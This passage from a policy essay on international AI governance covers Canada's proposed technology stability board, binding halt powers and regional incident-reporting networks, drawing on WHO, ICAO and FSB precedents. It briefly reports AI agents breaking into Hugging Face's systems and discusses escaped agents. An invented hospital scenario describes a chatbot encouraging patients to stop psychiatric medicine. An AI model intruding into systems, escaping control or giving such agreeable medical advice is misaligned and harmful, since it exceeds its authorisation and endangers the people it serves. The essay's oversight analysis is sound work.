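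Even a working channel would include only the two governments, and neither has promised to pass on a warning to a third country. Australia might therefore have learned nothing from it about the Medicare breach.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international body that would do more than pass on messages. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then discussed a "technology stability board" with counterparts from the G7 and G20 groups of large economies.

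The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) describes one specific task for the board, evaluating AI models before release. It does not specify who would belong to the board, how members would vote, what would happen if a model failed, or which governments, if any, had agreed to join.

The FSB is a natural model for Carney, who chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Martin (2026) explains in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the G20 created it after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It has no legal power over its members, who agree on standards, put them into their own laws, and review one another's progress.

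The Financial Stability Board (FSB) already gives authorities non-binding advice about AI. In August 2026, it published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey also wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks and to make sure their critical suppliers could too.

Canada's proposed board would evaluate AI models before release. The FSB, on which the proposal is based, does not approve financial products before banks sell them or examine banks itself. The new board would need access to the AI models, skilled testers and computing power, and it would have to decide what to do about a bad result. The FSB can also rely on members that already have legal authority over banks. Most governments have no comparable authority over frontier developers, few of which are outside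 the United States and China.

A narrower board could avoid some of these problems. It could agree on common tests for national institutes to run, and members could promise to keep a model off their markets until they had seen the results. Such a board would resemble the FSB more closely, though members would still need laws to keep that promise.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a more forceful proposal for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be based on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. A US-led body would have legal reach over most frontier developers, but other countries would have to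 trust American judgement about risks to their own people.

Carney has seemed open to American leadership. According to BetaKit, he reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for.

But the US government doesn't want a new body. A White House official said that the US would press G20 members not to establish AI oversight bodies, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The US also urged members to avoid new rules for AI at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). The FSB got its mandate from the G20, so US opposition closes off the most obvious way for Canada's board to get one, at least for now.

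Canada kept pushing for global AI governance. Carney met Xi on 17 November and spoke the next day at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where he cited biological hazards and risks to the economy, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Canada's account of the meeting with Xi mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney also reportedly proposed sharing lessons from AI incidents, which would need much less agreement than a board that vets models.

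On 3 December, when the board was still a proposal, Solomon told reporters that Canada wanted it set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Would a crisis change governments' minds?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals like the American one are to be expected until something goes badly wrong. The paper, published in March by the British think tank Chatham House, gives several reasons for the deadlock. The United States sees no benefit in international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights, and other countries worry about losing access to the technology. AI developers also outspend governments. Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the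 largest developers spend in a week.

A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction more costly than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Chernobyl led to nuclear conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and that the financial crisis produced the FSB and stricter rules for banks. They compare the financial crisis with the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and identify four things that affect the outcome:

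- whether people see the event as a shared crisis or an isolated failure
- whether someone has the authority to act, and others accept that authority
- whether channels for coordination already exist
- whether the main players' interests line up

Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they warn that one can produce bad rules as easily as good ones. The opportunity also closes when attention moves on. They therefore want governments and companies to prepare now. Some of that work has begun:

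| Preparation they recommend | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Draft treaties ready for quick adoption, with red lines already agreed | Experts have proposed red lines, but governments have not agreed on any |
| AI safety institutes with a formal role in a crisis and fixed triggers for using it | Their international network mainly compares testing methods |
| Technical means of shutting down models and distributing fixes | Mostly in developers' hands |
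| Back-channels between governments and between experts | The United States and China have agreed on a channel but not published how it will work |
| Better sharing of information between companies and governments | US officials are designing a procedure for reports from developers |

G7 finance officials also plan to rehearse. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister announced the exercises on 16 October but did not say when they would take place. A rehearsal costs little and could expose simple failures, such as alerts going to an unmonitored inbox.

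The historical argument is incomplete, because governments have sometimes agreed on strong rules before a disaster. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union banned military activity on the continent and let each other's observers inspect any station at any time. But they had far less to lose in Antarctica than the United States and China have in AI.

The events of summer 2026 tested the theory on a small scale. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack, the two powers had agreed on a channel and Canada had proposed its board, but Washington had also lobbied against new oversight bodies. This small shock got governments talking but did not make them give up any authority. A larger shock might make them give some up, or it might convince each power that it must control the technology before its rival does. Preparation makes sense in either case, because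 most of the items in the table would also help contain the damage.

### The case for binding powers

The best argument for a body that can issue orders is that the company or country taking a risk doesn't bear all of it. A developer that pauses loses ground to its rivals, and a government that makes it pause may lose ground to other countries. If everyone had to pause at the same time, nobody would lose ground. Recommendations can't ensure this, because whoever ignores them gains from the others' restraint.

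Governments object first on grounds of sovereignty. Voters can remove a national government that closes down a valuable industry by mistake, but they can't remove an international official. A partial answer is to limit how long an order lasts. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of halting. A halt is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

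Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting a system costs $10 million a day and would prevent $3 billion in harm. A three-day halt costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 1%. A 180-day halt costs $1.8 billion, so the chance would have to be above 60%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short halt that expires automatically, as WHO's recommendations do, but extending the halt should require much better evidence. The calculation is less useful when the possible harm is so large or so uncertain that nobody can agree on a figure for it.

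Secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors who examined a model's weights could leak them, and a country that believed some inspectors were spying for a rival would refuse them entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar fear through "managed access", which lets a country cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned activity. AI inspectors could test a model through a controlled connection without copying its weights. That might reveal what the model can do, but not whether its developer is secretly running a stronger one elsewhere.

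Even good inspection rules may go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none ever has. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

There is no legal remedy when a great power refuses to cooperate. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any order against themselves, and the five recognised nuclear powers only have to accept the IAEA inspections they volunteer for. The nuclear system still works reasonably well because it was designed mainly to stop other countries from building weapons. An AI monitoring system with the same exemption for the United States and China would not cover most of the developers it was meant to monitor.

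Smaller countries have some power of their own. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the EU followed. The United States, where Boeing is based, grounded it on 13 March. No international body had ordered any of them to act. A group of countries could similarly ban a suspect AI model from their markets, and losing those sales would hurt the developer. But the ban would protect them less than grounding an aircraft does, because an agent running in an American data centre could still attack computers in countries that had banned it.

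An international order would also be too slow for an attack in progress. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two days, and only OpenAI could have switched them off. The company running a system needs its own rule for stopping it, and a national authority should be able to enforce that rule. An international body would be more useful afterwards, to decide whether other developers should suspend similar tests until they have checked for the same weakness.

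### Should one body judge the evidence and give the orders?

Having one body both assess evidence and act on it saves time. National drug regulators, for instance, can review the evidence about a medicine and take it off the market. But companies can challenge them in court, and legislatures can change their powers. An international AI body would not face such checks unless governments created them.

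In the Ebola decisions, the committee was supposed to judge whether the outbreak met the definition of an emergency, yet its acting chair also weighed the harm a declaration might do. Experts whose finding automatically shut down a company's model would face the same temptation, along with heavy lobbying from the company. They might understate a risk because they objected to the shutdown.

WHO partly separates assessing a danger from deciding how to respond, since its emergency committee advises and the director-general decides. In July 2022, the committee could not agree on whether mpox was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one anyway. The experts' disagreement and his responsibility for the decision were both public. The separation is only partial because the committee advises on whether to declare an emergency as well as on how dangerous the disease is.

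For AI, it would be better for scientists to report dangers and for governments to decide whether to order action, with a duty to answer the scientists' reports. In American aviation, when the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days, stating whether it will act and, if it refuses, why.

Ninety days is too long to wait when an AI agent has escaped. An AI version could require the developer's home government to acknowledge an alert within 24 hours and give a reasoned answer within a week. The government could still refuse to act, but it would have to defend that refusal before anyone knew how the incident would end. Other countries could consider the answer when deciding whether to keep the model on their own markets.

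## How could local, national and regional offices work together?

Governments can't respond to an alert until someone notices that something is wrong. A security team may be the first to notice when an AI agent escapes, but a nurse, a teacher or a city official is more likely to notice most AI harms. They may know exactly what happened to one person without knowing that the same thing is happening in the next city.

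| Level | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: a hospital, school or city office | The person harmed, and often the conversation or decision involved | Help that person, save the evidence, stop using the system | Knowledge of cases elsewhere |
| National office | Reports from the whole country | Verify reports, use the law against a company or user | Cases abroad, and often people who can test a model |
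| Regional office | Cases in neighbouring countries that share languages and products | Pool testers and speakers of local languages, train national staff | Legal powers, except in the EU |
| Global body | Patterns across regions | Compare regions, alert every country | Legal powers, and any direct view of the harm |

The main reason to have regional offices is that experts are scarce. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Ten neighbouring countries probably can't each hire a team to test chatbots in their languages, but they could share one.

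The local level is weak even in health, which has had far longer to organise than AI. *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security*, a review of evaluations from 94 countries, found weak community-based disease surveillance in 31% of them and little involvement of hospitals or private companies in 26%. Only a comparison between regions would show that community surveillance was a problem in 48% of the African countries and in none of those in the Western Pacific.

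With AI, a hospital may also not know which model is inside the software it bought. The Future Society notes that investigators often can't tell which system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of their city governments' algorithms since 2020. These registers help when a public service fails, but they don't cover products outside city government, such as a chatbot on a teenager's phone.

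### Three systems with a regional level

WHO has the largest regional structure of the three. In December 2024, it counted 153 country offices with 4,584 staff under its six regional offices. The governments in each region in effect choose their regional director.

The regions and their country offices also get most of the money, about 70% of WHO's $4.2 billion core budget for 2026–2027, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025). Africa's share, $1.139 billion, is slightly larger than headquarters' share. WHO had planned a core budget of $5.3 billion but cut it, partly because the United States withdrew. The cuts have hurt the African office, whose workforce fell from 2,540 in January 2025 to 1,948 in July 2026 and whose core programmes are still $662 million short, according to its *Delivering for impact*.

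The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, is much smaller. It had 657 staff at the end of 2023, according to UNEG's *Institution Background*. IFATCA's *The Regional Offices* lists seven regional offices, in Bangkok, Cairo, Dakar, Lima, Mexico City, Nairobi and Paris, which help countries carry out regional aviation plans. According to the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2019), their directors report to ICAO's secretary general, and member states' compulsory contributions covered 93% of ICAO's regular budget.

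ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the APAC Regional Office and its Sub-Offices* shows that a regional office can serve many countries on a small budget. The Bangkok office and its two sub-offices have 57 personnel for 39 countries. Bangkok's regular budget for 2023 to 2025 was CA$12.87 million, or about CA$110,000 per country per year. WHO's African region has about US$12 million per country per year. WHO needs more because its country offices support health programmes, which an AI office would not have to do.

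But auditors also found weaknesses in running an office cheaply. China pays for ICAO's sub-office in Beijing, where 11 of the 13 personnel are on loan with short-term contracts. One specialist post there had no applicants and stood empty for more than 11 months, although its subject, aircraft navigation, makes up about 30% of the sub-office's work.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the model for Canada's proposed technology board, consults its regions through meetings. The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* describes six groups, set up in 2011, each with one co-chair from an FSB member and one from a non-member. In the Americas, the co-chairs are a governor of the US Federal Reserve and a deputy governor of the Bank of Jamaica.

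The groups typically meet twice a year and bring in about 70 jurisdictions that don't belong to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In a 2020 review, the FSB agreed to involve these non-members earlier, through working groups and surveys, and to make it easier for the groups' co-chairs to contribute to its main meetings. This suggests that non-members had often been commenting on work that was already well advanced.

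| | WHO | ICAO | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional structure | Six offices, plus 153 country offices | Seven offices, plus a few outposts | Six groups that meet about twice a year |
| Who leads it | A director whom the region's governments choose | A director who reports to headquarters | Two co-chairs, one from a member and one from a non-member |
| Best suited to | Work inside countries | Technical help with shared standards | Giving smaller countries a hearing |

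The FSB's groups would be a good model for discussing AI rules, since they give countries outside the FSB a regular chance to speak. But groups that meet months apart could not handle an escaped AI agent between meetings.

### What happens at the national contact point

WHO's national contact points are the closest precedent for national contact points for AI. They send reports to WHO's regional offices and pass WHO's warnings to the people who need them. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that all but one of the countries bound by the regulations had set one up.

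Having an office is not the same as having authority, however. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, received answers from 121 of the 196 contact points in late 2019, just before COVID-19:

- More than 35% needed officials in other ministries or agencies to clear a report before they could send it to WHO.
- 41% said that their lack of authority affected how quickly they could report.
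- 53% said the same of their worries about what WHO would do with the information.
- More than 10% had no system for being reachable at all times.
- Only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them.

Although the deadline is 24 hours, 28% of the offices said they usually took 48 to 72 hours. The offices reported these times themselves, and the 75 that did not answer may well be doing worse.

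The cause seems to be organisational problems more than bad faith. A companion study, *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, found no evidence that contact points were deliberately breaking the rules. The regional offices also helped. Contact points rated the regional workshops the most useful of all the support WHO offered.

AI contact points would probably have more trouble getting reports approved than health contact points do. Most health contact points are in a health ministry, which handles most outbreaks. If a chatbot harmed schoolchildren, the case could involve the ministries of education, health and digital affairs, and any of them might want to approve the report.

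### What went wrong with Ebola

The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August 2014. *The Ebola Outbreak* compares the recommendations of four high-level reviews that followed. For one of these reviews, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, examined WHO's global, regional and country offices.

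The assessors found that experienced staff at headquarters and in the African regional office had sent messages about how serious the outbreak was. Either the messages never reached senior leaders or the leaders did not grasp their significance. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, the regional office's core emergency team had fewer than 10 people for the whole region. Country offices complained that the levels above them did not respond and that emergency money came slowly or not at all.

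Politics made matters worse. Some national authorities at first denied that they had cases or played down the spread, and WHO was reluctant to challenge governments. Aid groups told the assessors that WHO was sometimes too close to governments to share information promptly.

A leaked WHO draft more bluntly called the heads of WHO's African country offices "politically motivated appointments", according to the Washington Examiner's *UN: We botched response to the Ebola outbreak*, an Associated Press story from October 2014. The regional director, Luis Sambo, had made those appointments and did not answer to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan. Time adds that, according to the draft, the office in Guinea failed to get visas for Ebola experts and delayed $500,000 in aid with red tape.

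Headquarters had also received warnings, so the delay cannot be blamed on the regional level alone. The assessors wanted to keep the regional offices but change who commands them in a crisis. A region's emergency team would normally report to the regional director. In a grave emergency, the team and the head of operations in the affected country would report directly to a global emergency centre, while the regional director dealt with presidents and ministers. The assessors also recommended a "no regrets" policy, under which WHO would send people and money early and blame nobody if they were not needed.

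They rejected the idea of a new emergency agency. From earlier cases, they estimated that founding one would take one to two years and cost at least $100 million, plus at least $100 million a year in overheads. The new agency would still have depended on WHO's experts.

Ten years later, *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*, from the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), proposed a more radical change. Country offices would be much smaller and report straight to headquarters, and regional offices would lead only on truly regional matters, such as guidance on sleeping sickness. The paper argued that WHO's decision to cut every region's budget by the same 14 to 15% suggested it was keeping governments happy instead of setting priorities.

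CGD would keep a modest role for country offices in outbreaks, because outbreaks start in villages, far from Geneva. Its argument is stronger for AI, because a tester can examine a chatbot from anywhere with an internet connection. Regional offices can add people who understand a conversation in Hausa or recognise a scam that imitates a local payment service, without needing an office in every capital.

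### What exists for AI

The EU has the only regional arrangement with strong legal powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states, so one information request from the office can serve all their governments. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems in their own countries. The AI Act requires each country to name a single point of contact, and a national authority that learns of a serious incident must immediately tell the European Commission.

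Only part of this is working so far. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems will probably have little effect before December 2027, so national authorities have few such reports to pass on to the regional level. Many countries also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

By contrast, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has started with expertise and no enforcement. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration creating an AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe (ASEAN, 2025). The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that the region's digital ministers had endorsed the network and that Malaysia would host its secretariat. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, a council of senior officials would set the network's direction.

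The network's aims include research, training and sharing good practice. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* says the network should support ASEAN's existing AI working group and its meetings of digital officials, which should limit duplication. ASEAN could also use the network for the incident-reporting pilot that Singapore's prime minister has proposed.

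A reporting network could build on Africa's AI strategy and a Latin American AI index, though neither is a channel for reporting incidents. The African Union adopted the continental strategy in July 2024, and its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, focuses on governance, national strategies and skills. The UN's regional commission for Latin America and the Caribbean works with Chile's national AI centre on the index, which compares how ready countries are for AI.

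The Future Society reports that India has announced a national AI incident database. It recommends that such databases record safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and malicious use, and that they take reports from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society. India's constitution lists 22 languages, so a national office there would face many of the same problems as a regional one.

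Some American states are building their own offices. New York's RAISE Act created one called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang recommend improving the state's data by making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. California's SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But both states' reporting thresholds are so high that a hospital worried about a chatbot's effect on three patients would have nothing to report.

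### Three hospitals and one chatbot

Local, national and regional offices most need to work together in cases of that kind. Suppose a company updates a popular chatbot, and the new version, when used in Kiswahili, agrees too readily with people who want to stop taking psychiatric medicine. This example is invented, but it resembles real cases in which chatbots appeared to worsen psychosis.

Three hospitals take part in a reporting scheme, two in Kenya (Mombasa and Nairobi) and one in Tanzania (Dar es Salaam). Each normally admits about one patient a month who stopped taking medicine after talking to a chatbot. In the month after the update, each admits three such patients.

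If admissions are independent, a hospital that averages one a month will see three or more in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. No doctor would raise an international alarm over that. But the three hospitals together average three admissions a month and had nine. The chance of nine or more is about 0.4%, so the pattern is much clearer to someone who can see the admissions at all three.

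This works only if nobody picks the hospitals after seeing their numbers. Among 100 hospitals, about eight would have three or more such patients in an ordinary month by chance alone. The regional office therefore has to include every hospital in the scheme in its count, and hospitals with no cases have to report that they had none.

The reports could then travel like this:

1. The doctors ask their patients for permission to save the conversations. They send a short form, in Kiswahili or English, with the date and the name of the app. They don't have to prove that the chatbot was the cause.
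2. Kenya's national office checks that the conversations are genuine and notices that its two hospitals have similar cases. Tanzania's office has only one hospital's report and might reasonably put it aside. Both offices copy the reports to the regional office on the day they arrive, marked as unconfirmed.
3. The regional office puts the nine cases together. Its Kiswahili speakers write 200 test messages and translate them into English. The chatbot encourages the user to stop taking medicine in 38 of the Kiswahili conversations (19%) but only 4 of the English ones (2%). With the company's help, the testers try the previous version in Kiswahili and get 5 (2.5%), which points to the update.
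4. The global body asks other regions to run the same test. They find the fault in Hausa but not in French. The body alerts every national office, and asks the government of the company's home country to make sure that the company responds.
5. The company restores the previous version. National offices tell hospitals to ask new psychiatric patients about chatbots, and tell the public not to stop taking medicine without speaking to a doctor. The three hospitals report their numbers for the next two months, so that everyone can see whether the change worked.

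The last step, replying to the hospital, is easy to forget. A hospital that never hears back about its report has little reason to file another, and without its later numbers nobody would know whether the repair had helped.

Delays are most likely at the second step. If Kenya's office had to wait two weeks for another ministry's approval, and the extra admissions continued at six a month, these hospitals would admit about three more people, and hospitals elsewhere would admit others. National offices should therefore be free to send an unconfirmed report without approval. The public warning could still require a ministry's approval.

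If offices send unconfirmed reports, some will be wrong, and a false rumour could harm a company. Keeping the reports confidential until the regional tests are complete would prevent most of that harm.

### Regional offices or a lighter network?

The Carnegie Council's idea of housing an observatory in an existing institution could also work at the regional level, so nobody would have to build new offices. A safety institute or university that already employs testers could do the work in step 3, with a small desk to coordinate it.

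A network would be cheaper than regional offices because it can use people whom governments already pay, but the offices need not be very expensive. Seven offices, each with the regular budget of ICAO's Bangkok office, would cost about CA$30 million a year in total. That is far less than the overheads the Ebola assessors expected for a new agency, but the real cost would probably be higher than CA$30 million because AI testers earn high salaries and the Bangkok office relies partly on borrowed staff.

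The drawback of building a network from existing institutes is that it would be weakest where governments have few experts and most need help. The founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes included only one African country, Kenya, and no Latin American countries. Richer members would have to pay for new testing teams in some regions, which would use up part of the savings from relying on existing institutes.

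How quickly reports travel depends less on the number of levels than on whether they have to pass through them one at a time. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to move through the Australian government, even though no regional office was involved. If every level gets a copy at once, an additional office need not slow anything down. The members of a network are equals, so in an emergency none can tell another to drop its other work. The network would need a rule like the one the Ebola assessors proposed, under which one office takes command once an incident passes an agreed threshold.

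Either design could duplicate existing work. When African governments were planning their own disease control centre, the Ebola assessors warned against creating a parallel system. AI incidents overlap with even more fields, since a faulty medical chatbot already concerns drug regulators and an escaped AI agent cybersecurity agencies. A small desk that forwards reports to those bodies would duplicate less work than an office with its own investigators.

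Political capture is the hardest problem, and a network doesn't avoid it. WHO's experience shows the risk of having a regional director who answers mainly to the region's governments. ICAO's directors report to headquarters, but its Beijing sub-office depends on its host for money and staff. A national safety institute is even more exposed, because it is part of a government. If an institute served as its region's hub and received a report about one of its own country's leading companies, its minister might want the report held back. Copying reports to the global body would make them harder to suppress.

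The lighter network seems the better place to start. AI work doesn't need offices in every country, and governments that are cutting WHO's budget are unlikely to pay for a second organisation like it. All members should jointly fund a few permanent staff at each hub, and the head of the hub should answer to the global body, not the host. Hospitals and citizens should be able to report directly to the hub if their national office ignores them. If a region sends few reports after two years, the global body should find out whether people there had few problems or had nobody to tell, and open a proper office if they had nobody to tell.
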